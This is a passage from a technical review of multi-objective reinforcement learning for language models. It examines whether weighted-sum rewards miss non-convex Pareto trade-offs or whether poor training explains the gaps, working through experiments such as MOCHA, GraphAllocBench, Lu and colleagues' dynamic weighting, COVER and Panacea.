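Hairi and colleagues prove that MOCHA can get within ε of Pareto stationarity with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The number also depends on the smallest weight. They tested MOCHA on KuaiRand, a dataset of interactions with short videos where the rewards include viewing time and likes, and report that it clearly outperformed the other methods. These results don't show that MOCHA reached unsupported points, because stationarity doesn't guarantee even weak Pareto optimality.

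*GraphAllocBench* tests non-convex fronts more directly, with rewards that jump, oscillate or stay at zero until the agent has allocated enough resources. It also runs each trained policy deterministically, so mixtures can't fill in the non-convex parts of the front. The best non-linear rule on these fronts was the smooth Tchebycheff rule, combined with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

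PPO with the smooth Tchebycheff rule reached the full ideal hypervolume on a simple problem with a convex front, but only 28% and 30% of the ideal on two of the hardest non-convex ones. The three other algorithms in the comparison did worse on those two. The 28% was an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The agent often spent resources on a demand without reaching the level at which the reward begins, a training failure that no selection rule can fix by itself.

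Training problems can also make weighted sums look more limited than they are. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* keeps the weighted sum but changes when PPO applies the weights. For each action, PPO estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO clips its updates, so it stops reinforcing a good action once the action's probability has risen by a set fraction.

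Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 for one stakeholder and −0.9 for the other, and its probability has already risen past PPO's clipping limit. With equal weights, the combined advantage is positive (0.05), so clipping removes the update. If PPO instead clips each stakeholder's term separately before weighting them, it removes the term with the advantage of 1, but the term with −0.9 still makes the action less likely.

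On a simulated humanoid robot that must trade speed against energy use, applying the weights at the start gave a hypervolume of 1.50 (in units of 100,000), and all the policies collapsed to a single trade-off. Applying the weights after clipping gave a hypervolume of 3.76 and a spread of trade-offs. The improvement came from better training towards the same weighted sums, so the missing trade-offs were not evidence of a non-convex front.

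## What experiments on language models show

A language model that samples its responses can mix the behaviours it has learned, so in theory its Pareto front does not curve inward. Many papers still report that some other method beats weighted sums. This can happen because no weights select the better trade-off, or because suitable weights exist but training with them does not reach it.

### The hull test

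To tell these cases apart, a developer can plot the reward vectors of all the policies they have trained, by any method, and draw the convex hull. Suppose training with weighted sums missed one of the plotted trade-offs. If some point in the hull is strictly better for every stakeholder, the missed trade-off lies inside the hull and no weights select it. Otherwise it lies on the outer edge, and for some weights no trained policy has a higher weighted sum. If training with those weights produced a policy with a lower sum, the optimisation failed. If it produced a different policy with the same sum, the two were tied.

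Suppose the rewards are helpfulness and harmlessness, and training on weighted sums has produced policies that score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). A policy trained another way scores (0.5, 0.5). This is inside the convex hull, because the midpoint of the first two policies, (0.55, 0.55), is higher on both rewards, so no weighted sum would rank the new policy first. If the new policy scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would be on the hull. Its equally weighted average would be 0.6, compared with 0.55 for the other two, so a run with equal weights that returned either of them would have failed to maximise its objective.

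With more than two rewards, we use linear programming instead of the plot. We look for a mixture of the trained policies that beats the trade-off for every stakeholder by at least t, with t as large as possible. If the largest t is positive, the trade-off is inside the hull.

New policies can only enlarge the hull, so a point inside it stays inside, though a point on the edge may later end up inside too. But a point inside the hull doesn't prove that the front is non-convex, because the point may not be Pareto optimal. In the example, the model might be able to learn a policy worth (0.55, 0.55). The developer can check this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on responses drawn equally from the first two policies. If the copy earns about (0.55, 0.55), the policy worth (0.5, 0.5) was badly trained and isn't Pareto optimal.

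The plot must show average rewards in the units used for training, because a change of units can make a straight front curved. Noise can also distort the plot. An accuracy of 0.4 measured on 100 problems has a standard error of about 0.05, and the policies that appear furthest out are often ones whose scores were too high by chance. The developer can reduce this bias by choosing the policies at the hull's corners with one set of prompts and measuring their rewards on another.

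A simpler check needs only a few runs with different weights. Suppose we raise one stakeholder's weight and keep the ratios between the other weights the same. Let x be that stakeholder's average reward and y the weighted sum of the others, so that training maximises kx + y and k rises from k₁ to k₂. If the optima are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), then

k₁x₁ + y₁ ≥ k₁x₂ + y₂ and k₂x₂ + y₂ ≥ k₂x₁ + y₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (k₂ − k₁)(x₂ − x₁) ≥ 0, so x₂ is at least x₁ when k₂ > k₁. This holds for an achievable set of any shape. If a reward falls when its weight rises, the cause is therefore training or noise rather than the shape of the Pareto front.

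### The argument for dynamic weights

Yining Lu and colleagues argue that developers should change the weights during training. They cite the supporting hyperplane theorem to conclude that a weighted sum can only select points on the convex hull of the front, so fixed weights miss any trade-offs where the front curves inward. They argue that this matters especially in online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from responses it has just sampled, because the randomness of those responses makes the relation between parameters and rewards highly non-convex.

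The geometric conclusion is correct if the front has a dent. But a non-convex relation between parameters and rewards doesn't by itself create a dent, so the argument needs evidence that the front of a real language model has one.

Their main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a set of mathematics problems called Math500. Each response could earn three rewards of 0 or 1:

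- *Accuracy* rewards the correct final answer.
- *Conciseness* compares the response's length with the average length of earlier responses.
- *Clarity* rewards explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second".

The experiments compared three settings of the reward weights. The accuracy-focused setting gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and the other two rewards 0.25 each. The balanced setting gives each reward about a third. The efficiency-focused setting gives accuracy 0.25 and the other two rewards 0.375 each. The experiments used GRPO and two related training algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO.

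### One multiplier for the whole reward

Their first method, hypervolume-guided weighting, tests the model on validation problems after every training step. It calculates ΔHV, the amount by which the new reward vector increases the hypervolume of those found so far, and multiplies all rewards in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

This number is 0.5 if the model has made no progress and approaches 2 if it has made a lot. The table shows the results with GRPO. Each run's front consists of checkpoints saved during training, and the figures are averages over that front.

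| Weights | Method | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | Fixed | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| Accuracy-focused | Hypervolume-guided | 0.850 | 619 | 0.970 |
| Balanced | Fixed | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| Balanced | Hypervolume-guided | 0.825 | 683 | 0.955 |
| Efficiency-focused | Fixed | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| Efficiency-focused | Hypervolume-guided | 0.840 | 731 | 0.967 |

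The new method is better on all three measures in the accuracy-focused setting, but its results are mixed in the other two. Across all three algorithms, it is better on every measure in four of nine comparisons.

These gains don't show that the method reaches unsupported trade-offs, because the multiplier is the same for every response and every reward, so the ratios between the weights never change. On the afternoon prompt with equal weights, doubling all the scores raises A and B to 1 and D to 0.8, so D still comes last. In plain REINFORCE, the multiplier acts like a change in the learning rate. It also weakens or strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Lu and colleagues found that the balanced REINFORCE run had the largest multipliers and did worse than the other two, and they warn that overly aggressive updates can hinder convergence.

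Even this effect disappears in the standard form of GRPO. Doubling all the rewards also doubles the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the multiplier cancels unless the KL penalty is part of the reward. The rise in accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 may therefore be mostly variation between runs.

The averages in the table aren't enough for the hull test, because an average of several policies lies in their hull whatever the shape of the front. But they do suggest that the three fixed-weight runs had not finished maximising their own objectives. The hypervolume-guided run with accuracy-focused weights did at least as well as all three on every measure, so its average result scores higher than theirs under every weighted sum of these measures.

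The check on rising weights also points to training or noise. Conciseness and clarity have equal weights in each setting, so the accuracy-focused runs should be the most accurate. In this set of runs, they weren't with any of the three algorithms. The differences are about one percentage point or less, so noise could explain them, but that would mean the three settings barely changed the trade-off.

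### Weights that follow the gradients

The second method does change the ratios. At every step it calculates the gradient of each average reward, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest. It takes the inner product of each gradient with the sum of all the gradients. A reward gains weight if its inner product is larger than the others', which means that a step along its gradient raises the total most.

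With GRPO, the method did at least as well as every fixed setting on all three measures:

| Method | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

It also had the best results on all three measures with REINFORCE. With RLOO, its responses were the shortest and clearest, but its accuracy was 0.820, compared with 0.830 for the efficiency-focused weights.

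These gains don't show that the method reaches dents either. Lu and colleagues derive the update from a two-level problem. The inner level trains a policy on given weights, and the outer level chooses the weights whose policy has the highest *unweighted* sum of rewards. If training were exact, equal weights would solve this problem, because their optimum has the highest unweighted sum by definition. So the method's target is a supported trade-off, and exact training with equal weights would also have produced any gain in that sum over the balanced run.

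In a dent in the Pareto front, the weight update moves the weights in the wrong direction. For example, the model without memory picks the museum with probability p on each of two afternoons and earns the two friends rewards of (p², (1 − p)²). At p = 0.6, the gradients are 1.2 and −0.8, and their sum is 0.4. The gradients' inner products with that sum are 0.48 and −0.32, so the first friend, who is already ahead, gains weight. Starting from equal weights, the model moves to p = 1, away from the compromise at p = 0.5.

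Changing the weights during training may still help, because the model learns some rewards faster than others. When Lu and colleagues trained on conciseness alone, the model gave its shortest responses around step 165. When they trained on clarity alone, it took more than 240 steps to reach its best clarity score. The gradient-based method soon cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy. A run with fixed weights at those final values would show how much of the gain comes from changing the weights and how much from choosing better ones.

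Other training settings affected response length more than the weights did. With REINFORCE and fixed accuracy-focused weights, responses averaged 837 tokens in the first set of experiments and 1,375 in the second. The second set used a different learning-rate schedule, almost no clipping and no token-level KL penalty. Changing the weights within either set moved the average by less than 200 tokens. Identical REINFORCE runs in the first set converged at very different speeds, so Lu and colleagues repeated each run three times and reported the fastest.

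Both methods gave limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses made the models less accurate. Unsupported trade-offs could matter here because the rewards conflict. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy and clarity tended to improve together, so there was less of a trade-off for weighted sums to miss.

Lu and colleagues also tested PAMA, from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025). Like MGDA, PAMA searches for updates that improve every reward, and it is guaranteed only to reach a Pareto-stationary point. In their reimplementation with GRPO, its accuracy was only 0.36, with responses of more than 1,900 tokens. Every other method did better on all three measures, so PAMA had stopped far from the front.

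### Rewards that fall during training

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) studies training runs in which some rewards improve while others get worse. Lu and Jiang tested nine training methods on nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using six datasets for mathematics, coding, instruction following, safety and summarisation. The methods included fixed weights, the gradient-based weights from the 2025 paper, smooth Tchebycheff and MGDA.

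*Interference* here means that a reward falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than a noise threshold, while another reward improves. On MATH-500, interference occurred in 19 of 30 REINFORCE runs, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Of those 19 runs, 18 used one of two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, only fixed weights caused interference.

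To check whether unstable training alone explained the fall in accuracy, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward separately. Final accuracy was 0.535 when they trained on accuracy alone and 0.359 when they trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 with the accuracy reward alone and by 0.141 with the sum, so most of the fall with the sum came from training on the rewards together.

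With equal weights, losing 0.14 of accuracy raises the weighted sum if conciseness and clarity together gain more than 0.14, so this result doesn't show whether the optimisation failed. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a long, correct solution that earns only the accuracy reward and a short, wrong one that earns the other two. The wrong solution has the higher weighted sum, 2/3 against 1/3, so optimising with those weights should lower accuracy. To favour the correct solution, the developer would have to give accuracy more than half of the total weight.

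Lu and Jiang explain such falls with a formula for one small training step. Let s be a response's weighted score and r one of its rewards. The step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs), where η is a small positive number, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Since exp(ηs) is about 1 + ηs, the new average of r is approximately

(average of r + η × average of rs) / (1 + η × average of s)

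To first order in η, the new average of r is the old average plus η times the covariance of r and the weighted score s. So the average of a reward rises if responses with higher weighted scores tend to get more of that reward, and falls if they tend to get less. In the example with two solutions, the covariance between accuracy and the weighted score is −1/12.

The formula fits some of the results. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the covariance between helpfulness and the weighted score was negative on about 42% of prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04, while the score for following constraints rose by 0.19. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though the covariance between accuracy and the weighted score was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the formula covering only one step. Overfitting could also explain it, since they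 measured the covariance on training prompts and the accuracy on test problems.

They therefore also study when training can stall. Let V be the average weighted score and V\* its highest possible value. They look for conditions under which some positive number μ satisfies

½ × |gradient of V|² ≥ μ(V\* − V)

When this holds, the gradient can't vanish before V reaches its maximum. Lu and Jiang's formula for μ gives a larger value when the model already gives the best response a high probability, which could explain why the same method works on one model and stalls on another. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that violates them won't always stall. The conditions also require that the gradients from different tokens mostly reinforce each other, and Lu and Jiang say that whether they do depends on the model.

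### COVER and the hull test

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a reward's weight whenever that reward's covariance with the training signal drops below a target. With a high target for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Over three runs, average final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER, up from 0.358 with fixed equal weights, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

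If we leave clarity aside, both policies pass the hull test, because neither is better on both accuracy and conciseness. COVER gains 0.077 in accuracy and loses 0.1 in conciseness, so its policy has the higher weighted sum when accuracy's weight is more than about 1.3 times that of conciseness. With equal weights, the original policy scores higher. The improvement in accuracy is therefore consistent with a move along a convex front to a trade-off that suits the new weights. We would need a third policy between these two to detect a dent in the front.

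In other cases, COVER seems to improve training itself. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak with fixed weights but by only 0.04 with COVER. COVER's final accuracy of 0.65 was also the highest of all the methods. But on XSum, a summarisation dataset, training with fixed weights shortened the summaries from 44 tokens to about 4, so they covered almost nothing in the article, and COVER didn't prevent this.

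Lu and Jiang applied the smooth Tchebycheff rule to each response separately, not to the average rewards. As the coin flip between A and B showed, this changes which policy is best, so their experiment doesn't test whether the rule can find unsupported averages. Although the rule can reach dents, and it also lost at least 0.10 of accuracy from its peak on both small Qwen2.5 models, this result doesn't count against dents as an explanation.

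### Panacea's convex fronts

In an earlier study, *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the whole Pareto front with a single model. They put the reward weights into the network itself by adding a small trainable matrix, UΣVᵀ, to each weight matrix they adapt. Σ is diagonal, and some of its entries are the reward weights multiplied by a learned scale. They draw random reward weights for each training batch, and users can later choose any weights without further training.

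They prove that this recovers the entire front, with either weighted sums or the Tchebycheff rule, under two assumptions:

1. For every choice of weights, the model reaches the highest possible value of the combined objective.
2. The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

The first assumption rules out failed optimisation, and the second makes the achievable set convex. Zhong and colleagues call both "easy to satisfy", but they are the two points in dispute. A small added matrix probably can't produce every distribution, and the experiments above suggest that training often falls short of the optimum. The assumptions also don't resolve ties for raw rewards, although the KL penalty in Zhong and colleagues' reinforcement-learning objective does.

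Researchers tested the method on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, using two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They evaluated eleven sets of weights, spaced 0.1 apart, and described the resulting fronts as smooth and convex. On one of the models, this result held for three random seeds.

For the other, Zhong and colleagues also trained eleven separate models with reinforcement learning, one for each set of weights. The single model found a better front, even though researchers usually treat separate models as the upper limit for this problem. Both approaches maximised weighted sums, so the separate models missed trade-offs because of how they were trained, not because they used weighted sums. They suggest that the single model benefits from sharing what it learns across weights.

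They also compared weighted sums with the Tchebycheff rule under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. In this table, higher hypervolume is better, and lower sparsity means the points are spread more evenly.

| Model | Rule | Hypervolume | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Weighted sum | 0.322 | 0.30 |
| Llama 1 | Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 0.95 |
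| Llama 2 | Weighted sum | 0.337 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | Tchebycheff | 0.334 | 0.53 |

If the front had a large dent, we would expect the Tchebycheff rule to find more of the front than the weighted sums did. It didn't, which is evidence against a large dent but doesn't exclude a small one. Hypervolume can also fail to reveal missing trade-offs, as it did in Deep Sea Treasure. In this comparison, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the model ranked the better response in a labelled pair higher. The convexity theorem doesn't apply directly to this measure because it isn't an average reward over the model's own responses.

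### Claims that geometry is the problem

Several other papers mention non-convexity when weighted sums perform badly, but their evidence often suggests that training is the cause. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) tested two algorithms that used weighted sums to decide how much each kind of training data should count in aligning a language model. The results changed in a "highly irregular" way as the weights changed, which the paper attributes to the non-convexity of large neural networks. If the optimiser is exact, a non-convex Pareto front can't explain this irregularity, because it would make the optimum jump, but raising one reward's weight would still never lower that reward.

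The failure is more visible in the text of the responses. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which also trains models for helpfulness and harmlessness, shows examples in which the competing methods repeat phrases or give extremely short replies. One of them, RiC, became less coherent as harmlessness got more weight. The paper's own models gave fluent answers for the same three sets of weights, so good responses were possible. A plot of rewards alone might not reveal these problems, because a reply of a few words can be perfectly harmless.

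*One Model, Many Goals* proposes MERIDIAN, a method that addresses both training and the geometry of the front. It adapts copies of the model to different weights separately, then moves the shared parameters towards the adapted ones so that the gradients for different weights interfere less. It also replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. The paper reports denser coverage of the front and better access to its extremes. A weighted sum selects the extremes when nearly all the weight is on one reward, so they can't be in a dent in the front, and the better access to them must come from better training. The denser coverage could have the same cause.

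*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* most directly claims that both problems occur. It studies models that take the desired weights as an input and trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. It describes an *optimisation gap*, where conflicting gradients fragment behaviour across weights, and a *geometric gap*, where weighted sums can't recover non-convex parts of the front. In its experiments, fixing only one gap was not enough.

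That result is consistent with a non-convex front, but also with a convex one, where a Tchebycheff rule can still help by breaking ties. To show that the front is non-convex, researchers would need to find a policy inside the convex hull and show that the same model can't learn to match the mixture that beats it. None of the measurements described here does this, so there is not yet good evidence that any language model's Pareto front is non-convex when the model samples its responses.
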